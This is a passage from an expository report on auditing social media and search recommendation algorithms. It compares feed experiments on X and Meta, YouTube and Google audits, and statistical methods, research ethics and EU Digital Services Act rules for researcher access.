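A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in both feeds for some participants: 784 at the start and 599 at the end. This is the system half of the audit. A language model, Llama 3, classified the posts and accounts:

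| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

X's ranking promoted conservative posts more than liberal ones, though liberal posts remained almost twice as common in this mostly non-Republican sample. The largest change was a drop of more than half in posts from news organisations. Both conservative and liberal outlets appeared less often.

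For Republicans and independents, the conservative share of political posts rose only from 52.4% to 54.2%, which seems too little to change anyone's mind in seven weeks. The mix of sources changed more, with more posts from activists and fewer from news organisations. An activist's post about the war in Ukraine may be more persuasive than a news agency's report on it. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes, because everyone who switched got both at once.

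Gauthier and colleagues propose that the effect lasts because the ranking changes whom people follow. Someone who discovers an activist through the ranked feed and follows them will still see the activist's posts after returning to the chronological feed. People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists, by about 0.18 SD, but no more likely to follow liberal accounts.

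The extension allowed a more direct check because it recorded a chronological feed even for people who had been using the ranked one. Ranking can't affect which accounts appear there, so any difference between groups must come from whom people follow and how often those accounts post. At the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the ranked feed contained 9.0 percentage points more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had stayed on the chronological feed. There was no such difference before the experiment.

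This is the study's best evidence that a ranking can have a lasting effect, but the comparison involves only about 150 people if a quarter of the 599 started on the chronological feed, as in the full sample. All of them had agreed to install the extension.

The experiment also didn't switch the algorithm on and then off again for anyone. The people who made new follows were still on the ranked feed at the end. The people who switched off kept the accounts they already followed, but the experiment doesn't show which of those they had found through the ranking. Gauthier and colleagues' explanation combines results from the two groups. To test it, researchers could return half of the people who switched on to the chronological feed for another two months, remove the accounts followed during the experiment for a random half of those who returned, and then ask about everyone's opinions again.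 If follows maintain the effect, opinions should shift back mainly among the people whose new follows were removed.

The order of events is also uncertain. People may follow conservative activists because their opinions have already changed, their opinions may change because they read those activists, or both.

### Explaining the conflict with Meta's results

The two experiments conflict less than their headlines suggest. Both found that switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on attitudes, and neither found a change in affective polarisation. The new result is the effect of switching the algorithm on, which nobody tested on Facebook or Instagram.

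Users' earlier exposure to the algorithms could explain this pattern without any difference between the companies. PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026) reports that Gauthier and colleagues suspected from the start that first exposure has a permanent effect, which switching the algorithm off later would not undo. The leaders of the Meta project raised a similar possibility in 2023, noting that the platforms had existed for many years before the experiment.

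The results on X fit this idea well. After seven weeks with the algorithmic feed, people who had switched to it held roughly the same opinions as people who had used it all along. People who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one also kept opinions close to these. Only people who used the chronological feed throughout held noticeably different opinions.

One difficulty is that many of these users had probably used the ranked feed before, because it was the default. If first exposure had a permanent effect, they should already have experienced it. They may have left the ranked feed quickly, or the effect may fade after a year or two. The ranking they saw in 2023, after Elon Musk had bought Twitter, may also have differed enough from the earlier one to affect them again.

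In experiments cited by Gauthier and colleagues, leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced polarisation, and leaving it before the 2020 election reduced self-reported votes for Trump, although the second result missed the threshold its researchers had set in advance. Leaving removes posts from followed accounts, which a chronological feed keeps, so these results fit the theory that the effect comes from the accounts people follow. But people who leave Facebook also gain hours of free time and read less news, so the comparison with switching feeds is only rough.

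Differences between the platforms probably also explain part of the disagreement. About 47% of the posts in X's chronological feed were political, against 13.5% of the average Facebook feed and 5.3% of the average Instagram feed. The studies used different classifiers, but classification errors are unlikely to account for such a large gap. Facebook's ranking also showed less political content than a chronological feed, while X's showed more. Someone who switched on Facebook's ranking in 2020 might therefore have seen less political content, with little effect on their opinions.

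The experiment can't show whether X's conservative tilt was deliberate, because a deliberate boost would produce the same feeds as ranking posts by engagement. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the ranking promoted whatever was most engaging, which happened to be conservative in that setting. If he is right, the same software could push opinion to the left in another country or year.

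Timing also matters. Guess and colleagues ran their experiment during a presidential campaign, when most voters had made up their minds and saw political messages everywhere. The X experiment ran in the summer of 2023, when there was no national election and the criminal cases against Trump were still new, so people could form an opinion of the cases from what they happened to read. But timing alone can't explain why switching off the algorithmic feed on X had no effect that same summer.

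The studies also look further apart than they are because they measure different outcomes. Measures of polarisation can miss a shift that moves everybody in the same direction. Suppose Democrats average 30 and Republicans 70 on a scale from liberal to conservative. If a feed moves both groups 3 points to the right, the gap is still 40, and a study of issue polarisation finds no effect. Gauthier and colleagues asked about policy priorities and recent news, where such a shift is visible. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* adds that these opinions may change within weeks, while party loyalty may take much longer.

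Piccardi and colleagues changed affective polarisation within ten days by altering only how prominent hostile posts were. The ranked and chronological feeds on X, by contrast, differ in many ways, and the effects of those differences may partly cancel out.

Earlier exposure is the only one of these explanations that accounts for why switching the ranking on and switching it off had different effects on the same platform in the same summer, though differences between the two groups of users could also account for it. To separate earlier exposure from the other explanations, researchers would need to switch a ranking on for people who have never used it. Meta could do this by giving a random half of new accounts a chronological feed for their first few months, then asking the same questions that Gauthier and colleagues used.

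### When everyone's feed changes

Every experiment described so far changed the feeds of a few thousand people while millions of others kept theirs. This makes the groups easier to compare, because a participant's assignment can hardly affect people in the other group. But it also means the experiments do not show what would happen if everyone's feed changed. Participants with a chronological feed still read posts by people who were writing for the ranked one, and many of the links their friends shared came from ranked feeds. Iyer lists this limitation among those that Guess and colleagues acknowledged.

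The experiments estimate

individual effect = (outcome with a ranked feed, others ranked) − (outcome with a chronological feed, others ranked)

The public debate is usually about a different quantity:

collective effect = (outcome if everyone has a ranked feed) − (outcome if everyone has a chronological feed)

Suppose 8% of all posts on a platform are political rants, and the ranking raises this to 10% of what people see. In an experiment, a participant who switches to the chronological feed sees 8%, so the individual effect is 2 points. Now suppose the platform drops the ranking for everyone. Over the next year, people who used to rant for attention find that it no longer works, and rants fall to 5% of all posts. The collective effect is 10 − 5 = 5 points, of which the experiment measured only 2.

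Milli and colleagues note that the Meta experiment's design doesn't cover changes in what users produce. Clementson (2026) builds a broader argument on this point in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, which describes engagement ranking as a selection environment. Some messages spread further than others, the people who post learn which ones do, and the supply of messages gradually changes for everybody, including people who never use the ranked feed. A ranking could therefore do serious harm even if experiments on individual readers find little or no persuasion.

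The argument is plausible, and Gauthier and colleagues' results suggest one way it could work. If the ranking brings activists new followers who stay, they have a larger audience and more reason to keep posting. But Clementson's essay is a commentary and doesn't measure the supply of posts. Mixed results on persuasion are equally compatible with a large effect on what people post and no effect at all.

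The effect of changing everyone's feed at once could also favour ranking. A chronological feed always puts the newest post on top, which rewards frequent posting. If Facebook adopted one for everybody, publishers of junk news might respond by posting much more often. Untrustworthy content would then rise by more than Guess and colleagues found.

To measure effects on supply, researchers have to change the feeds of people who read each other. A platform could assign whole communities, such as everyone in a town or a dense network of friends, to the same feed and compare what members post after six months. This requires far more participants, because people in one community resemble each other and each adds less information:

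effective sample size = number of people / (1 + (community size − 1) × similarity within communities)

If an experiment assigns 40,000 people in 400 communities of 100, and the similarity within communities (intraclass correlation) is 0.05, the effective sample size is 40,000 divided by 5.95. The experiment is then about as informative as one that assigns 6,700 people individually. The communities would also not be fully isolated, because people in different towns follow the same celebrities and newspapers, and those accounts would keep writing for the ranked feed used by the rest of the country.

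When a platform changes its algorithm for all users, effects cannot spread from a treatment group to a control group. When X raised the weight of replies to friends' posts in July 2026, everyone who posts there had the same new incentives at once. Researchers already collecting posts from a fixed sample of accounts since the spring could check whether those accounts began to write differently. But they would have no control group on X, so they would need to rule out changes in the news as the cause, perhaps by following the same authors' posts on Bluesky.

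## How to reconcile system measurements with user evidence

The feed experiments on X and on Meta's platforms seemed to conflict partly because they estimated different effects. The two halves of a sociotechnical audit can seem to conflict for the same reason. An audit might find that a ranking promotes hostile posts, while a study of users finds no change in how they feel. Before deciding that one of them is wrong, researchers can work through these questions in order:

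1. Do both halves estimate the same quantity? If not, can a further measurement link them?
2. Do they cover the same people and the same period?
3. Did people pay attention to the content that the audit counted?
4. Could measurement error have hidden a relationship, or created one?
5. Was the user study large enough to detect an effect of the size that the audit implies?
6. Did the system and its users change each other during the study?
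7. If the gap survives all this, does it come from goals that conflict?

Asking the questions in this order saves work because researchers can usually answer the first three from the two studies' methods. Questions about error and sample size need calculations, and testing for feedback may need a new experiment. More data also won't resolve a disagreement between studies that estimate different things.

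### An invented disagreement

Suppose an audit of a social network finds 8 hostile posts per 100 in the time-ordered feed and 12 per 100 in the ranked feed. In a separate experiment, researchers remove 8 hostile posts per 100 from the ranked feed, leaving 4, and people feel 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale. A field study then pays people to switch from the ranked feed to the time-ordered one for two months. They end up 0.3 points warmer than the control group, a difference that is not statistically significant. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is common, and it could lead to one headline that the ranking spreads hostility and another that it does no harm.

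The audit counts posts and the field study measures feelings, so they can't contradict each other directly. The experiment links them:

predicted effect = extra hostile posts per 100 × effect of each = 4 × (2 / 8) = 1 point

The prediction of 1 point assumes that each post removed has the same effect. If people react mainly to whether hostility is a regular part of their feed, going from 12 hostile posts to 8 might do much less than going from 8 to 4, and the prediction would be too high.

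The prediction would also be too high if people in the experiment read posts more closely than they normally do. If ordinary users scroll past half of the extra hostile posts without reading them, the prediction falls to 0.5 points. The experiment may also have recruited people who react more strongly than most, for example by admitting only those with political feeds, as Piccardi and colleagues did on X.

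The field study can't rule out the prediction of 1 point. Suppose its standard error is 0.8. The 95% confidence interval then extends about 1.6 points either side of the estimate, from −1.3 to 1.9. Both 1 point and zero fall within that range, so the null result does not contradict the audit.

The probability that a study will detect a real effect of a given size is its power. With a standard error of 0.8, an estimate has to reach about 1.6 points to be significant. If the true effect is 1 point, that happens only 24% of the time, and a study that does get a significant result in the right direction exaggerates the effect by more than half. To have 80% power at the usual 5% threshold, the study needs

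standard error = effect / (1.96 + 0.84) = 1 / 2.8 ≈ 0.36

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold, and the 0.84 is the extra margin that puts 80% of estimates beyond it. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the researchers would need about five times as many people.

A larger study could produce a real contradiction. If it estimated an effect of 0.1 points with a standard error of 0.3, its interval would run from about −0.5 to 0.7 and exclude 1 point. But the prediction is also uncertain. If the experiment's 2-point effect has a standard error of 0.6, the 1-point prediction has a standard error of 0.3. The 0.9-point difference between prediction and estimate then has a standard error of √(0.3² + 0.3²), or 0.42, so it is only just significant.

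Feedback could instead increase the effect. During two months with a time-ordered feed, people might unfollow accounts that post too many insults. If this cuts hostile posts in that feed from 8 to 6 per 100, the gap between the feeds grows to 6 posts per 100 and the predicted effect grows to 1.5 points. Researchers can check for this by recording feeds throughout the field study and recalculating with the later numbers.

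### When noise hides a relationship

Many user studies look for a correlation, such as one between the hostile posts people saw and how they feel, without changing anyone's feed. Random errors weaken such correlations. A measure's reliability is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between people, and the standard formula for the weakening, called attenuation, is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

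Suppose the true correlation between exposure and attitudes is 0.5, and the reliability is 0.5 for the exposure measure and 0.8 for the attitude questions. The observed correlation would be 0.5 × √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.32. A study would need about 75 people to detect it with 80% power, compared with 30 if both measures were perfectly reliable.

Self-reported exposure can be much less reliable. Parry and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.38 between reported and logged use, which implies a reliability of 0.38 squared, or 0.14, if the logs are perfect. The correlation of 0.5 would then shrink to 0.17, and researchers would need about 270 people to detect it.

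Researchers can reverse the formula to estimate the true correlation, but this also multiplies the margin of error. The formula applies only to random errors, not to errors that depend on people's mood.

In a randomised experiment, noise in the answers to attitude questions widens the confidence interval around the average difference between groups. It also makes the effect look smaller when researchers express it in standard deviations, though it does not shrink the average difference in scale points.

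Errors in the system measurements also change the predicted effect. If misclassified posts shrink the measured difference between two feeds by a quarter, as in the earlier example of labelling political videos, then a measured gap of 4 hostile posts means a true gap of about 5.3. The predicted effect rises from 1 point to 1.3, provided the experiment counted its own posts correctly.

### YouTube: 36% or 3%?

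Researchers have studied YouTube's recommendations with bots, with real users and with a mixture of both, and the results seem to disagree. In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023), Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues trained 100,000 sock puppets to resemble viewers from very left-wing to very right-wing. Each sock puppet watched 100 videos that matched its assigned politics, for 30 seconds each. It then started from one of those videos and kept following YouTube's "up next" recommendations.

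Channels on existing lists of extremist, conspiratorial and otherwise problematic sources supplied 1.2% of the recommendations at the first step and 2.5% at the tenth, after which their share fell. About 36% of the sock puppets got at least one such recommendation. The recommended videos barely became more politically extreme. On a scale from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right), the average for very right-wing accounts rose from 0.77 to 0.79.

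In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) used a browser extension to record the videos that 1,181 Americans watched in the second half of 2020 and the recommendations shown beside them. They counted a "rabbit hole" when someone followed a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel without already subscribing to any channel of that type. Only 3.0% of participants did this.

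The figures of 36% and 3% refer to different events. Haroon and colleagues counted accounts to which YouTube offered a problematic channel, while Chen and colleagues counted people who followed such an offer under strict conditions. Dropping the conditions about subscriptions and increasing extremity raises Chen's figure to 7.3%. Counting video visits instead of people lowers it to 0.01%.

The 36% figure also sounds more alarming than the underlying rate. If 2% of recommended videos came from problematic channels and recommendations were independent, the chance of getting at least one such video among 20 would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about a third.

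The two studies also cover different people and channels. Very right-wing accounts were one of five groups of sock puppets, but heavy viewers of extremist channels are rare. In Chen's sample, 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. Haroon and colleagues' list of channels was broader in some respects, since it included socialist and religious conservative channels.

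The sock puppets accepted every recommendation, and Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on what real users click. Among real users, people who already subscribed to at least one alternative channel accounted for 93% of views of such channels. For extremist channels, the figure was 85%. About half of the views of both types came directly from pages outside YouTube. Chen and colleagues could not confirm that people looked at every recommendation on their screens, so someone who didn't follow a recommendation may have missed it rather than rejected it.

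#### A model in which both results are right

In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) simulated a recommender that produces both kinds of result. The simulation had 600 users and 600 items, which ranged from far left to far right. Extreme items appealed strongly to a few users and hardly at all to the rest. The recommender suggested items that similar users had already consumed.

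When the simulated users picked recommendations at random, extreme items became more common. For users who started with one far-right item, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% over 20 steps. When users instead chose according to their preferences, they consumed no more extreme items than they would have picked from the whole catalogue.

The simulation used a single set of parameters, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compare it to an existence proof. It shows that a simple recommender can produce both results, but not that YouTube's recommender works this way.

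#### Bots that imitate real users

To find out how much the recommender contributes to what a person watches, researchers need to compare the person's actual viewing with what they would have watched by following recommendations. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) makes this comparison using 125 viewing histories chosen from the browsing records of a large American panel. Most of the histories came from heavy consumers of far-right videos.

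For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The others followed fixed rules: one took the top sidebar recommendation each time, another a random one from the sidebar, and another a random one from the homepage. For each rule, the researchers calculated

user's contribution = partisanship of the person's own videos − partisanship of the rule-following bot's videos

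Under all three rules, the real people watched more partisan videos than the bots that relied on recommendations. The gap was largest for people who had watched the most far-right content.

A hypothetical example shows how this fits with the sock puppet audit. Suppose 30 of a viewer's next 60 videos are far-right, while a bot with the same history that follows recommendations gets 15 out of 60. Researchers who ran only the bot would find that a quarter of its videos were far-right and might blame YouTube, although the viewer watched twice as many.

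However, the people in the panel used YouTube with its recommendations switched on, so YouTube had probably recommended some of their 60 videos. The experiment therefore compares following every recommendation with a normal mixture of recommendations, searches, subscriptions and links. It can't show what people would watch if YouTube recommended nothing. Earlier recommendations may also have helped form the tastes that the calculation attributes to the user.

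Hosseinmardi and colleagues measured how recommendations respond to a change in viewing by switching some bots from far-right videos to moderate ones. Far-right recommendations almost vanished from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos of the switch, but a few remained on the homepage after 90. A field study that persuades people to change their viewing could therefore end before their recommendations have fully adjusted.

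#### Changing the recommendations people get

None of these studies tested whether recommendations change anyone's opinions. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in four experiments with 8,883 participants on an imitation of YouTube. In three of the experiments, participants watched a first video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more from recommendations taken from YouTube. In the slanted version, three of every four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, compared with two of every four in the balanced version.

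The slanted version raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose to watch by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12 points. But its effects on policy opinions were mostly indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions came from one of the minimum-wage experiments, where conservatives moved 0.03 to the right on a scale from 0 to 1, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05.

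The opinion scales had reliabilities of 0.87 to 0.94, so noisy questions don't explain the null results. The experiments also had 80% power to detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the study.

However, the change in viewing was small. With four choices per person, 6 to 12 percentage points is only a quarter to a half of one video. If replacing a whole video with one from the other side shifted opinions by 0.06, replacing half of one would shift them by 0.03, about the smallest effect the experiments could reliably detect. The null results are good evidence that a moderate slant has little effect in one sitting, but weaker evidence about someone whose viewing changes completely.

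Liu and colleagues defend their sessions, which averaged 23 minutes, by pointing out that persuasion experiments are usually much shorter. The median exposure in the studies they reviewed was 101 seconds, and many of those studies found strong effects. Their fourth experiment also used a stronger treatment, in which participants watched a fixed sequence of videos and could not choose. Sequences that became more extreme had no more effect than sequences that didn't, but the experiment had only 1,032 participants, divided among several groups, so it could have missed a small difference.

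#### What remains open about YouTube

After these adjustments, the main unanswered question is about feedback over several years. YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019 and said this halved the time people spent watching borderline content and harmful misinformation from recommendations. Chen, Hosseinmardi and Liu all used data from after the change.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that if the older system had radicalised some viewers, those viewers might appear in the 2020 data as people who subscribe to extremist channels and find the videos for themselves. They found that people who had expressed more hostile sexism in a 2018 survey watched more videos from alternative and extremist channels in 2020. This suggests that the attitude came before that viewing, but many of them had probably been using YouTube before 2018 too.

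### Google Search: results and clicks

People may read partisan news because Google shows it to them, because they choose it from the search results, or because they go looking for it elsewhere. *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2022) studied these possibilities during the 2018 and 2020 American election campaigns, using a survey and a browser extension that saved volunteers' search results.

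They scored each news site from −1, if only Democrats shared it on Twitter, to 1, if only Republicans did. The table shows how far the average score for strong Republicans exceeded the average for strong Democrats:

| News sites | Gap in 2018 | Gap in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| In Google's results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Visited from those results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Visited in all browsing | 0.206 | 0.134 |

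(The published version had slightly fewer participants, 275 in 2018 and 418 in 2020 according to Northeastern University, so its figures may differ a little.)

Robertson and colleagues conclude that users' choices drive partisan news reading more than Google's algorithm does. The evidence supports this, but the largest gap, between Google's results and all browsing, doesn't come only from choices among those results. All browsing includes sites that people reached by typing an address or following a link on social media. The comparison between the results and the visits that followed is more direct.

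That comparison is also better for 2020 than for 2018. In 2018, the researchers took clicks from Google's own activity history, which included searches from before participants installed the extension. They had 279,680 clicks but only 105,327 pages of results, so many of the clicks came from pages they had not recorded. In 2020, the extension recorded both over the same period, and the gap was still more than twice as large in clicks as in results.

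People don't read every result on a page, and they click most often near the top, so Robertson and colleagues gave higher-ranked results more weight. This correction is reasonable, but it can't show which links a particular person read.

The small gap in Google's results mostly disappeared when the researchers accounted for people's search terms and demographics. Whether to make that adjustment depends on the question. Suppose one person searches for "border crisis" and another for "asylum rights", and they get different news sites. The researchers should adjust for search terms if they want to know whether Google treats partisans differently when they search for the same thing. They shouldn't if they want to know whether partisans end up with different news, because the choice of search terms is part of what causes that difference.

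The study didn't measure changes in opinion, so it can't show whether Google's results influenced anyone's views.

Averages can also hide effects on a few people. In 2020, 7.2% of participants accounted for 90% of the visits from Google's results to unreliable news sites. If a change to the ranking shifted only those people's opinions, by 5 points, the average effect would be 0.36 points, and an experiment on all users would need a standard error of about 0.13 to detect it with 80% power. Researchers would do better to recruit more of the people who visit such sites, as Hosseinmardi and colleagues did with far-right viewers.

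### Three records from one news app

Outside researchers rarely have a platform's own records of what users asked for, what it recommended and what they opened. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) compared all three for 1,583 users of a mobile news app from January to June 2026. The audit measured relationships between the records without changing anyone's recommendations.

Users' stated interests seemed to match their clicks well, but not much better than other people's interests did. For 77% of users, the category they clicked most was among the interests they had selected. When Park randomly matched users with other people's interests, the figure was still 62%, because many people like the same popular categories.

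Park also compared each user's selected interests with their three most-clicked categories, dividing the number of categories in both lists by the number of distinct categories across the two. If someone selects politics, sport, technology, health and culture but mostly clicks on politics, crime and weather, one of the seven categories is in both lists, so the score is 0.14. Users' average score was 0.23, compared with 0.16 for the random matches. People's stated interests therefore partly reflect what they read but leave out much of it.

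Recommendations accounted for few clicks. When the app had logged a recommendation list for the same user and day as a click, the list contained the clicked article 11.29% of the time. Random lists of the same length, drawn from all the articles the app recommended that day, would contain it 9.13% of the time. The difference is statistically significant but small. Most clicks came through other parts of the app, including 65% through headline sections.

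Even the 11.29% doesn't show that the recommendations led to the clicks. The logs don't record whether a list appeared before or after a click, or whether the user scrolled far enough to see the article. If an experiment made these lists more varied but people's reading hardly changed, one likely reason would be that most of their reading didn't come from the lists.

The app's recommendations also looked much more varied than people's clicks, partly because there were more recommendations than clicks. If the app recommends 60 articles in eight categories and someone opens three, those three can cover at most three categories, even if the person chose them at random. To compare the two fairly, Park repeatedly sampled as many recommendations as the user had clicks and measured the variety of each sample.

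The average gap on a variety score from 0 to 1 was 0.288 before this correction. After it, the gap was 0.032 among users with at least five clicks and close to zero among those with at least ten. An auditor using only the raw figures would have greatly overstated how much people narrowed their own reading.

A different measure still showed some narrowing. Park squared each category's share of a user's clicks and added the squares, so a higher total means more concentrated reading. Four clicks in four categories give 0.25, while three in one category and one in another give 0.625. Among the 251 users with the most complete data, clicks scored 0.082 higher than an equal number of recommendations.

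### When the goals conflict

Park points out that a gap between recommendations and clicks is not necessarily a fault. A newsroom may want to offer a broad range of news to readers who mostly want football. An audit can measure the gap precisely, but that measurement doesn't establish whether the app should serve the newsroom's aim or the readers' preferences. The same problem arises when people engage with posts they say they don't want.

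Combining the two results into one average doesn't solve this. Suppose a news app tests two rankings:

| | Articles read per day | Readers who feel well informed |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking A | 10 | 50% |
| Ranking B | 8 | 60% |

An analyst could combine the columns by expressing each result as a percentage of the best one in its column, but which ranking wins then depends on the weights. With equal weights, ranking A scores 100 for reading and 83 for feeling informed, an average of about 92, and beats ranking B, which scores 80 and 100, an average of 90. If the analyst counts feeling informed twice, B wins with an average of 93 to A's 89.

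It would be more useful to report both columns and say that ranking B results in two fewer articles per reader per day, but another 10% of readers feel well informed. A larger study could estimate those numbers more precisely, but the publisher would still have to decide whether the trade-off was worthwhile.

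## Access, consent and regulation

A news publisher can measure both what its rankings recommend and how readers respond, because it runs the app. Outsiders have to find ways to measure both without the company's help. Condom-Tibau and colleagues distinguish three obstacles: outsiders can't change a platform's software, can't see its data, and don't know how its internal processes produce the results. Being unable to change the software mainly hampers user audits, and the other two obstacles mainly affect algorithm audits.

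| Who | Algorithm audit | User audit |
|---|---|---|
| Platform staff | Full logs | Any change to the feed |
| Auditors hired under EU law | Inside access to systems and tests | Surveys, or tests that the platform runs for them |
| Researchers with EU data access | Internal records | Only with their own volunteers |
| Other outside researchers | Test accounts, extensions, donated data | Extensions, paid switches, custom feeds on open networks |

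### What stops outside researchers

Large platforms' terms of use generally forbid automated data collection without permission. Sandvig helped to bring a case in which an American federal judge concluded in 2020 that breaking a website's terms is not in itself a crime under computer-misuse law. A company can still close researchers' accounts or sue them for breach of contract.

A platform may still block an audit when users have consented to it. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose browser extension collected political advertisements from volunteers' feeds. Facebook objected that the extension also gathered information about people who hadn't agreed to take part. The researchers replied that these people were advertisers, whose advertisements were already public.

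Platforms have also closed the interfaces that researchers used to download posts in bulk. X ended free access in 2023. In August 2024, Meta shut CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, and now offers approved researchers a more restricted service. Even unrestricted access to these interfaces would supply only part of the data an algorithm audit needs, because a list of public posts and their like counts doesn't record which users were shown each post.

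Extensions avoid some of these limits, but Google controls what they can do in Chrome. Since mid-2025, Chrome has run only extensions built to a newer standard, Manifest V3, for ordinary users. The old standard let an extension's own code decide whether to block each request for a web page's content. Now the extension must usually give Chrome a list of blocking rules in advance. This affects ad blockers most, so anyone reusing the ad detection from Lam and colleagues' swap may have to adapt it. Rearranging posts is less of a problem, because extensions can still read and alter a page after it loads.

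The new standard also bans extensions from downloading new code from the researchers' server. If a platform changes its layout and breaks the extension, the researchers may have to submit a new version to Google's store and wait for approval. If they waited three days during a ten-day experiment, they would lose almost a third of their data. Researchers can reduce this risk by storing details such as the name of the page element that contains a post in a separate settings file, which the extension may still download.

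Browser extensions can't reach a phone's social media apps. Apple keeps iPhone apps separate from each other, so a research app can't rearrange somebody's Instagram feed. Android lets accessibility tools read the screen if the user agrees, but they may also capture private messages and bank balances. Volunteers on either system can record their screens, which shows researchers what they see but doesn't change it. To change what people see on a phone, researchers mostly have to pay them to switch a setting, use a browser instead of the app, or install a modified app for an open network.

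### Other people's posts

Someone who installs a browser extension can agree to share their own answers and behaviour, but their feed consists mostly of other people's posts. The 1,256 people who completed Piccardi and colleagues' experiments viewed about 158 posts a day for ten days, or about 2 million views in total. Researchers couldn't ask every author for permission. Ethics committees may not consider the authors either, since many treat research on public posts as outside their remit.

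Private posts need more care because an extension can read whatever the volunteer sees, including posts that friends shared with a limited audience. A study that moves content between feeds could show a friend's private post to a stranger. Swapping advertisements can also reveal private information, since a partner who is shown a run of advertisements for fertility clinics can infer something about the person who first received them. Letting participants delete advertisements before sharing them, as Lam and colleagues did, reduces this risk.

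Linking survey answers to platform logs makes the data more sensitive than either would be alone. A survey might record that an anonymous participant is anxious and votes Republican. If the participant's log contains posts from a village school and a local football club, somebody could identify them.

Researchers can remove names and faces and replace each author's account name with a random code. If they use the same code for an author throughout, they can still count the authors in a feed. But anyone can find out who wrote a public post by searching for its exact text, so removing names is not enough if the researchers publish that text.

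A safer method is to classify posts on the participant's own device and send back only totals, such as "158 posts, 17 hostile", so that the researchers never hold the posts. However, they then can't check the labels, on which much of the audit may rest. One compromise is to collect a small random sample of posts, with names removed, and use it to estimate the labels' error rates. Large language models also need more computing power than many volunteers' laptops have, which is one reason to send posts to a server, as Piccardi and colleagues did.

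### Risk and disclosure

An automated account can watch videos about self-harm for a week, and the only people this might harm are those who check the labels. Finding such videos in an algorithm audit does not justify showing them to volunteers in a user audit.

Researchers can often reduce exposure to harmful content instead of raising it, as one of Piccardi and colleagues' two experiments did. But reducing exposure can't establish what happens when it rises, because people may respond more strongly to an increase. If researchers need to test an increase, they can keep it within the range ordinary users already see, exclude especially vulnerable people, and decide beforehand when to stop the experiment, for example if anger in the treated group rises 10 points above the control group's.

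The surveys can also reveal that a participant is in danger. A team that asks about mood every day needs a plan for responding to anyone who reports suicidal thoughts, including who will read the answer and how soon.

Participants need enough information to decide whether to take part, but telling them the hypothesis can change their answers. Researchers can usually describe what will happen to the feed without saying what they expect to find: "We may move some posts up or down, and you may see more or less political content." An ethics committee should decide whether the description leaves out anything that would change a reasonable person's decision to take part.

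After the last survey, the researchers explain the study's full purpose, a step known as debriefing, and let people withdraw their data. They can't do this earlier, so a six-month follow-up leaves participants partly uninformed for six months. If the study showed anyone false posts, the debriefing should correct each claim, because people can't work out from a general warning which posts were false.

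### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) imposes its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These companies must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, such as harm to elections, mental health or children (Article 34), and reduce them (Article 35).

Under Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms must explain the main criteria behind their recommendations in plain language. Platforms that offer several options must let users switch between them at any time, using a control that is easy to reach from the feed. Under Article 38, the largest platforms must offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling, which means using personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. This option needn't be in time order, and neither article expressly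 makes it the default. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users choose a feed without profiling and to stop switching them back to the profiled one.

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. Auditors check whether the platforms meet their duties under the Act, and the audit reports go to the European Commission. Auditors get far better access than academics, including to the platforms' internal systems.

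Article 40 gives researchers two routes to data. The first covers publicly accessible data, such as public posts and their like counts, and is also open to researchers at non-profit organisations. The second covers internal data. A researcher applies to a national regulator, usually the one in the country where the platform has its European headquarters. The researcher must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish the results free of charge. If the regulator approves the application, it sends the platform a formal request, and the platform has 15 days to ask for changes on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that releasing them would endanger security or trade secrets.

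The Commission set out the detailed rules for internal data in a separate "delegated act", which took effect on 29 October 2025. The act's examples of data that researchers can request include individual histories of exposure and engagement, and the results of A/B tests. Exposure histories would fill the largest gap in most algorithm audits, because they cover phones and don't depend on who installs a browser extension. But Article 40 gives researchers no right to change anybody's feed, so they would still need volunteers for a user audit. Their research must also concern systemic risks in the EU.

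The Commission has enforced researchers' access to public data. In October 2025 it announced preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had made access too burdensome. In December it fined X €120 million for three breaches, including obstructing researchers. It objected that X's terms barred eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, for example by scraping. Platforms therefore can't use their terms to block researchers as freely in Europe as they can elsewhere.

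### What the official auditors checked

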